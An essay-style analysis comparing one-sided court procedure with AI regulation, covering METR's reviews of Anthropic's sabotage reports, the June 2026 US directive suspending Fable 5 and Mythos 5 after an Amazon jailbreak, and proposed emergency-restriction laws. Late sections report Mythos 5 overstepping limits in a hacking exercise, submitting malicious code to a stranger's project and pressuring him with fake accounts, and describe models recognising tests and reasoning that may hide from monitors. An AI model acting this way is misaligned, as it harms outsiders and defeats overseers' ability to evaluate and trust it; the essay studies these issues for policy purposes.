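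| Subject | Date of review | Criticisms dropped | METR on the evidence | METR on Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Significant issues fell from six to three, minor ones from 17 to nine | Adequate overall | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Two significant, six minor | Several weak sub-claims | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
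| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | One significant, one minor | Inadequate | Agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence |

An outsider could have made some of METR's most important criticisms using only the public documents. In March, METR objected that Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios to test whether Opus 4.6 would misbehave. If the model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it acts elsewhere. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. In its later review, METR pointed out that a model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction could still speed up progress dangerously.

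Other errors emerged only because METR could ask questions. In 2025 Anthropic initially told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Anthropic's safety argument relied partly on reading that reasoning, and a model penalised in training for suspicious thoughts may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

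Nobody outside the company could have discovered this from the text, and Anthropic seems not to have known either. An English applicant's duty to make proper inquiries would cover such a mistake, but here the inquiry came only after an outsider's question.

Anthropic's older tests had become too easy to reveal much about Opus 4.6, so it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none thought it could. It also disclosed, in its published description of the model, that five had at first given more worrying answers and that it had then followed up with them. In March METR criticised this follow-up as a possible source of pressure, but accepted that all five had changed their answers.

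By its third review, METR had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also now had the survey form, on which the most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. METR had good access but had still repeated part of Anthropic's mistaken account, and it took a second round of questions to correct it.

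Access sometimes helped Anthropic's case too. METR dropped one criticism after the company privately explained why Opus 4.6 had become more willing to help with safety research. Anthropic also told METR that a flawed test had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers can't check these judgements themselves because the explanations remain private.

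In 2025, METR could not directly verify some of what Anthropic told it, including estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It did not use the veto, and its checks led METR only to reword one minor point to protect confidential information. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow the company only to remove sensitive details.

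All three reviews supported Anthropic's overall conclusion, but the last two relied partly on evidence from after the public began using the model. In March METR said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May METR (2026) wrote that on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It was persuaded by the results of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. A regulator that had to decide before release could have commissioned similar tests, but it would not have had the evidence from public use.

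Neither team was fully an opposing party. Barrett and colleagues argued against the submission and were independent of DeepMind, but they had no access to private evidence and could not compel answers. METR had that access and received answers, but it had no duty to argue against Anthropic and worked on terms Anthropic had agreed to. The errors about the chain of thought and the survey suggest that access made the larger difference.

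### Which developers get reviewed

All of these reviews depended on a developer's cooperation. DeepMind chose to publish its safety case. Anthropic (2025) described its first sabotage report as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose, and chose to release METR's review with it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

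Developers with weak safety cases have more reason to keep them private and turn reviewers away, so the published reviews may make developers' safety cases look better than they typically are. The reviews also show how the process works when a developer answers questions willingly. A company that wanted to mislead METR would have found it easier than misleading a court with the power to punish it.

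A cooperative developer still chooses what reviewers look at. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report covered the section on automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic published its next report in August. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The Next Web reported the scale of the gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

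METR might not have found the gap even if it had reviewed those sections, since Anthropic did not know about it. But a reviewer could have asked for proof that the filters were running. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of these reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

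## Restricting a model before its developer is heard

All of those reviews depended on the developer's cooperation. In June 2026 the United States restricted two Anthropic models against the company's wishes, which made Anthropic the absent party (arrangement C).

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers that blocked requests resembling hacking.

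Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

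Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it now needed a licence to export either model to any country, or to share it with any "foreign person" anywhere. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign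 military intelligence* reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

Lutnick cited the laws he was using but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic could not learn from either ground what was wrong with its safeguards or how to fix them. An American judge who issues an order without notice must at least describe the injury it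 is meant to prevent.

The department often sends such letters privately, for example to tell chip companies that they need a licence to supply a particular customer in China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. It was also unclear whether the department had the power to send it. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The firm also notes that Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access.

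### Amazon's report

Amazon was in roughly the position of an ex parte applicant. It brought the accusation, and the government acted within about a day. Unlike such an applicant, Amazon had no duty to tell officials about facts that weakened its accusation. An obvious question about its findings was whether other models could do the same thing.

The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little, at least as far as Amazon's findings went.

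Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its models back, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a security company, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". According to Dawn, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

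Officials gave broader reasons for the order. One told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level of danger. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Another source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

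Urgency can be a good reason to act on incomplete evidence. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people could use the model, and if Amazon had found part of a much larger flaw, a week's delay might have been very harmful. But government systems needed hardening because of the model's abilities, not because of Amazon's discovery. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

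It is not clear how carefully officials checked Amazon's claims. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* relays a Wall Street Journal story that the government asked security experts to validate them first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that, when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. Any check of Amazon's report itself must have been quick, because Amazon called on Thursday evening and the government issued its ultimatum early on Friday afternoon.

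Anthropic did get some chance to respond. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other staff told officials that other models could reproduce the jailbreak's results, but only after the government had said it would impose the controls. Anthropic also said that it had received only verbal evidence and had to infer which report the government was relying on, which would make it hard to answer the accusation properly.

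An earlier hearing might have led to a better-informed and better order. The Supreme Court relied partly on this reasoning about the rally in *Carroll*. Anthropic could have explained that a ban on foreign users would shut out everyone. It could also have asked the government to exempt its foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards, or offered to block Amazon's technique while keeping the model online.

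Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the order would cut everyone off and used export law for that purpose. It accepts that governments may need to license dangerous models, but calls this decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or agreed threshold. The government had also been feuding with Anthropic, and in February the defence department labelled the company a supply chain risk. That history made it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to punish the company. Published reasons would have helped them judge, even if the government had kept the technical details secret.

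### How the controls ended

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked who had evaluated the evidence, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic could reasonably have expected to find several of the answers in the original letter.

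The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada. The company asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the suit produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

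While Anthropic was negotiating, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the main worry was who might be using the model. Mayer Brown notes that this second letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

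Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, it is harder to understand why there was an emergency, although strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap.

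In return, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and set aside computing power for government testing. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the government reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define what would count as either, and did not promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal next time. (Spencer Fane, a law firm, had represented Legion, so it was not a neutral observer.)

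When the government considered lifting the controls, the situation became arrangement A, with the public as the absent party. Amazon helped to review the evidence and CAISI ran tests, so the government did not rely only on Anthropic's account. But neither Amazon nor CAISI had a duty to argue for keeping the restriction, and the public could not examine the detailed terms of the commitments that helped to end it.

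### A restriction without an order

OpenAI accepted a restriction at about the same time without receiving any such directive. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, initially released it only to a small group of trusted partners. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, reports that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company agreed to it because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

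Such a request is quick and can be much less disruptive than an abrupt shutdown. Customers who had not yet received GPT-5.6 did not have to rebuild their products overnight, as some of Fable 5's customers may have had to. But a request creates no order that a customer could ask a court to cancel, and officials do not have to record the evidence for it.

OpenAI's consent is also weak evidence that the restriction was justified. Two weeks earlier, the government had taken a competitor's models off the market after it refused to withdraw them. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's supposedly voluntary process for sharing new models. A developer in that position might accept a restriction it thought unnecessary, and no one would then argue on behalf of its customers.

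### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, two of the four members who wrote to Lutnick, proposed the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. Section 8 of the bill's July text in the U.S. House would create a procedure for emergency restrictions. In August another member, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September, Kelley reported. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

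The Secretary of Commerce could issue a final or provisional order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would require a written finding that stated its factual basis and main reasons. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary could issue it before a technical assessment was complete.

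The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, even before a provisional order. If a risk were so imminent that there was no time for these steps, the Secretary could skip them, but would have to explain why in writing and give the developer that explanation with the order. This is close to the rule for one-sided court orders, except that the official who wants to skip the hearing also decides whether skipping it is justified.

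Every order would have to describe the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them, and the circumstances that created the risk. If the developer could fix the problem, the order would have to explain how. Lutnick's June letter would not have met these requirements. He would also have struggled to justify acting without notice, since officials had spent hours talking to Anthropic that morning.

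A developer would have ten days from receiving a provisional order to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The table compares the slowest timeline the bill allows with that of a temporary restraining order from an American federal court.

| Day | Provisional order under section 8 | Restraining order without notice |
|---|---|---|
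| 0 | The developer receives the order | The judge makes the order |
| 2 | | The restrained party can normally get a hearing on a request to dissolve it |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing | |
| 14 | | The order expires unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision after the hearing | |
| 45 | The order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it | |
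| 135 | A final order made on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it | |

A developer that requested a hearing on the first day would get a decision by day 30. The provisional order would then lapse within another week unless the Secretary made it final. The developer could also apply at any time to have the order rescinded, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Applying for rescission might be faster for a company like Anthropic that could quickly train a new classifier.

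The Secretary could renew a final order every 90 days, with no limit on the number of renewals, but would have to make a new finding on the current facts each time. The Secretary could not, however, keep a model offline through successive provisional orders, because each new one would need materially different facts.

### Who would hear the developer

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order and give the developer all the information the Secretary had relied on. Under this rule, Anthropic would have received Amazon's report if the government had relied on it. But the Secretary would still make the decision, and could delegate the hearing to an officer of the Secretary's choosing. At a return hearing in court, by contrast, the applicant has to persuade a judge who had no part in bringing the case.

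The right to information also may not cover evidence that the Secretary disregards. Suppose CAISI had tested Amazon's technique on five older models on Friday morning and found that all five gave the same answers. If the Secretary ignored this result and relied only on Amazon's report, section 8 would not clearly require the department to hand the result over. Someone applying to an English court without the other side being heard would have to disclose the result and draw the judge's attention to it. The bill could fix this by requiring the Secretary to disclose all material information the government holds, including anything that counts against the order.

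The developer might not know whether such a result would help it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". Anthropic could argue that help from GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was publicly available. But a separate exception for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model like these. The government could reply that Congress did not want a model's risk to be excused because another risky model offers the same help. The bill does not settle which reading is right, so the main factual dispute of June 2026 could become a legal one.

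A developer could not ask a judge to review a provisional order until the Secretary had made a final one, unless it claimed that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, was unconstitutional. That exception does not obviously cover a claim that the Secretary had used a valid power for a bad reason, such as to punish a company for its politics.

If the Secretary rescinded a provisional order or let it lapse, there would be no final order, so courts could hear only those constitutional claims. The June restriction lasted 18 days, well within the 45 that section 8 allows. Under that section, Lutnick could have lifted it before any hearing decision was due, and Legion could not have brought its case, which argued that the government had exceeded its powers under a statute.

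A court reviewing a final order could set it aside only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The judge would ask whether the Secretary had acted reasonably, rather than decide afresh whether the model was dangerous. The order would normally stay in force during the case. Breaking it could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. Section 8 has no equivalent of an English applicant's undertaking in damages, and provides no compensation for a developer or customer harmed by a mistaken order.

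These limits are meant to stop a judge from suspending an order for a few days while reading the papers, which could do great harm if a model really were about to help someone attack a power grid. But forty-five days is a long time for a company to go without an independent hearing, especially since judges already handle emergencies at night and by telephone. Congress could keep the Secretary's power to act immediately and let a judge review the order within, say, two weeks.

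### Who else could take part

Under Section 8, only the developer has the right to a hearing or to apply for rescission. Customers who had built products on the model would have no right to be heard by the Secretary. A cloud company that knowingly helped the developer run a restricted model would have no such right either, even though the order would bind it. The clause on court review does not specify who may sue, so a customer might be able to challenge a final order if it could show that the order had harmed it.

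The people whom a model might harm would have even less of a role. If a developer applied for rescission and submitted new test results, the Secretary would have 14 days to assess them. The Secretary would have to consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security but would not have to invite anyone to argue that the results were inadequate. This would be another one-sided application, this time by the developer, and section 8 would not expressly require the developer to disclose facts against its own case.

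Outsiders might not know that a provisional order existed. The Secretary would have to send it to several congressional committees within three days, but the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions. In June, the public learned about the restriction quickly because Anthropic announced it. A developer embarrassed by an order affecting only an internal model might prefer to say nothing, in which case a critic with useful information for the Secretary would never hear about the order.

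The bill is also meant to stop officials from avoiding section 8. It would bar the government from using any other law to restrict a model on the ground that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if the government tried. But in his letter, Lutnick relied on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that section 8 did not apply to an ordinary export control. Anthropic would presumably reply that the real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack. A court might have to decide which reason was the substantial one using a letter in which the Secretary had explained neither.

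### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's rival draft, which Politico published in October 2026, would require the government to go to a federal court to block a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show the court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

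A judge would protect the developer much better from a hasty or political decision. In June, Lutnick would have had to persuade someone outside the administration that Amazon's report justified taking the models away. If the government had asked for an order without notice to the developer, the ordinary rules of court would presumably have applied, unless the draft replaced them. The government's lawyer would then have had to tell the judge any material facts he knew against the order, such as a test showing that other models could do the same. Section 8 contains no equivalent duty.

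The advocates' criticism has force, however, when the model is dangerous and the developer has most of the evidence. Suppose a developer's internal test shows that a new model can take over industrial control systems, but the government has heard only a vague warning from an employee. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove the danger to a judge, and the developer could make this harder by keeping quiet about the test. Section 8 would let the Secretary act on a preliminary view and demand better evidence afterwards.

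Both bills therefore depend on how early and how fully developers disclose what they know. Court approval would be a smaller obstacle if the government already had the internal test, or if a judge could restrict the model for a few days on limited evidence, as judges do with freezing orders, and require the developer to produce its records before the return hearing.

### The European Commission's powers

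In the EU, a developer normally gets a hearing before its model is restricted. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety, which requires authorities to give a company at least ten working days to make its case before they act against it.

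The authorities can act without first hearing the provider if the matter is too urgent. They must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review their decision. This resembles a one-sided order followed by a return hearing, but the regulation sets no fixed deadline for the later hearing, and the Commission would review its own decision. The provider could also challenge that decision in the EU courts.

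The Commission has more ways to gather evidence than a judge does. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and appoint independent experts to help. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a suspected danger, and companies that build products on a model can complain that its provider is breaking the rules. These sources can supply information that a developer might leave out. But sending an alert or a complaint does not make the sender a party who can see the developer's reply and answer it.

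The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before asking for a restriction. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the provider's promises legally binding and close the matter. This is a more formal version of the bargain that Anthropic struck with Lutnick, but the dialogue is still between the regulator and the developer.

| | Who decides? | On whose evidence? | Who can contest a restriction? | When? |
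|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | The Commerce Secretary | Amazon's report and, by Kessler's account, the government's own assessment | The letter offered no procedure; a customer sued | After it took effect |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (proposed) | The Commerce Secretary | Whatever the Secretary relies on | The developer; perhaps others in court | Before the order unless there is no time; a court only after a final order |
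| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | The government's | The developer | Presumably before the restriction, except in an emergency |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The developer's documents, the Commission's evaluation, experts and complaints | The developer; others would find it hard | Normally at least ten working days before |

These procedures mostly protect developers from unjustified restrictions, and do much less for someone who thinks a regulator was wrong not to restrict a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but section 8 would not require the Secretary to answer the referral or give reasons for doing nothing. The Commission similarly has no duty to restrict a model when its scientific panel raises an alarm. If a developer persuaded either regulator not to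 act, it would have done so without a hearing at which anyone could oppose it.

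## Where the comparison with courts holds and where it fails

Someone who wants the state to appoint an opponent for AI developers can build an argument on the court rules:

1. A submitter with a stake in the decision leaves out facts that count against it.
2. The decision affects people whom the regulator does not hear.
3. Courts can rely on disclosure alone because the absent party soon arrives and can have the order set aside. When a regulator decides about a model, nobody arrives.
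4. The submitter knows the facts that count against it.
5. The regulator resembles a judge, who depends on the parties for evidence.
6. Two-sided argument is a good way to settle the question.
7. An opponent improves decisions by more than it costs in delay, leaked secrets and more guarded disclosure.

Therefore the state should appoint an opposing party.

Few of these premises hold equally for a developer that wants to release its model (arrangement A), a developer that supports restricting its own model (B), and a government that restricts a model based on evidence from others (C).

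### Premise 1: interested submitters leave things out

The histories of the FBI, Abbott and Boeing support this premise for A. The argument requires only that some submitters leave out some important facts and that the regulator cannot tell which ones. It can therefore still hold if AI developers volunteer a lot of bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their agents' break-ins, and a company that expects an employee or a user to reveal a problem may prefer to announce it first.

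In B, the developer has the opposite temptation, to exaggerate. American drug companies have shown how useful a safety warning can be to a business. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created the "citizen petition" in the 1970s so that ordinary people could raise concerns about food and drugs, but brand-name manufacturers have used it against cheaper generics that were about to compete with their own drugs. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) notes that delaying a generic by even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

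The FDA denies 92% of petitions against pending generics, according to research cited in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, but the petitions can still cause delay. Feldman's *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour "Citizen Petitions"* started from 249 petitions and identified four that were very probably the last obstacle to a generic reaching the market, all of which the FDA denied. A petitioner can profit from a warning that officials never believe if reviewing it delays the generic.

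A developer in B warns about its own product, so any restriction affects it first. It might still gain overall if the regulator later imposed the same restriction on weaker rivals. Critics of AI regulation call this regulatory capture. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded to them in August 2026 by calling the debate a false choice, though he acknowledged "trust issues".

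A developer might also exaggerate a model's dangers to advertise it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) cites an alarming story in OpenAI's published description of GPT-4 that left out the human prompts and interventions involved. The article suggests that such stories may be "the best advertising money can't buy". But developers work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out. A warning that sounds like marketing may therefore be about a real danger that outsiders cannot yet see.

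Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a good test case. In April 2026 the company said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access to selected organisations and put more than $100 million into helping them secure their software. Sceptics accused the company of hype. In June the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measured the ability to exploit flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

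The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Twenty-one large organisations reported a much larger number of serious vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview arrived, but they had also begun spending far more on looking for them. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited and had already been searched by other AI tools.

Anthropic's warning was therefore largely justified, but it covered two abilities, and the evidence was much better for one than for the other. An opponent in B could have addressed them separately and asked whether an older model with the same budget would have found the same flaws.

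The premise also holds in C, where the submitter is whoever accuses the developer, as Amazon did in June.

### Premise 2: someone affected is absent

The public is absent from A, but it is less clear that it needs a representative, because the regulator already acts for it. However, the regulator has to balance the interests of people who want to use the model against those of people it might harm. The developer already argues for the first group. An opponent would argue for the second and leave the balancing to the regulator.

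A public office like the consumer advocates in electricity regulation would be a better choice to challenge developers' safety submissions than whoever volunteers, because a legislature could fund it and define its job. The FDA's petition process was open to every citizen, but drug companies had the money and the motive to exploit it. In AI, the best-informed volunteer would often be a rival developer, which would benefit from delaying a competitor's launch. Campaign groups have less of a commercial interest, but they choose which risks to campaign about, and few could afford to test a frontier model.

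That job should be limited to arguing that the developer has not shown the risk to people outside the company to be acceptable. A claim to speak for the public in general would be less honest, because the office would have to guess what millions of people want. The legislature would also have to decide which people the office protects. An American office instructed to protect Americans might have had no argument to make about OpenAI's agent breaking into an Australian government portal.

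In B, the absent parties are rivals and users. Rival developers can hire their own lawyers if the regulator tells them what is happening, so they need notice more than they need a representative. Users are as scattered as the public in A, though each usually has less to lose. In C, the absent party is the developer, which is well able to speak for itself.

### Premise 3: nobody arrives to contest the decision

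Apollo's freezing order ended after two months because Nexedge came to court and showed what the recording contained. When a regulator accepts a misleading safety submission in A, there is no equivalent party to correct it.

Releasing a model publicly provides a real check on the developer, because thousands of users and security researchers start probing the model immediately. Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards two days after the launch. But these people see only how the model behaves, not what the developer told the regulator, so they cannot point out that it was false, and they have no right to make the regulator reconsider. They may also start testing only after the harm has occurred. If the developer uses the model only internally, as OpenAI did with the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, they never get to test it.

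A legislature could create something like a return hearing by making approvals expire. An opponent could be present when the developer applied for renewal, even if the first decision had been too urgent to include one. Safety cases suit time limits well. The sample case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in the tools around the model, after which the developer must write a new case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives another reason for a time limit. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe partly because it had little awareness of its own situation, but the reviewers noted that developers are working to increase such awareness because it makes a product more useful.

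The premise is weaker in B, because rivals may well object once a restriction applies to them, though they may not know what evidence led to it. The premise is false in C, because Anthropic was arguing with officials before the June directive arrived and announced the directive publicly the same day. Anthropic lacked a prompt hearing before someone independent, and appointing an opponent would not have provided one.

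### Premise 4: the submitter knows the adverse facts

In the court cases, the applicant usually knew the hidden fact. Princess de Polignac, for example, knew who had paid for the house. But an AI developer may not know whether its model is dangerous, because the model may behave differently during testing.

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) says that Needham and colleagues and several other teams had documented it by 2025, and reports a replication on 37 openly available models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six openly available models it studied represented tests and ordinary use differently somewhere in their internal processing. A model can therefore register the difference without mentioning it.

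The most worrying evidence comes from a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model worked on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

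In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put eight models through 100 similar simulated exercises. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and checked its written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
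| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic could truthfully tell a regulator that the rate had fallen from 60% with Mythos 5 to 1% or less with three newer models. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested for alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or were just better at noticing the test. A developer could disclose every number it had and still mislead the regulator, because it did not know which explanation was right.

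The model's answers to questions do not reliably predict its actions either. In replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 often said, when questioned separately, that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" and 16 pieces of evidence that the target was real to the model's own notes, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

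Test recognition can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might attack a target it believes is imaginary but leave a real one alone. Järviniemi and colleagues still count such attacks as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had wrongly called its real target simulated. But in B, a developer could sincerely overstate its model's danger because the model had recognised the test.

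Awareness of being tested may have little effect on how some models behave. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For the more capable Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimated whether that awareness had made those choices better or worse.

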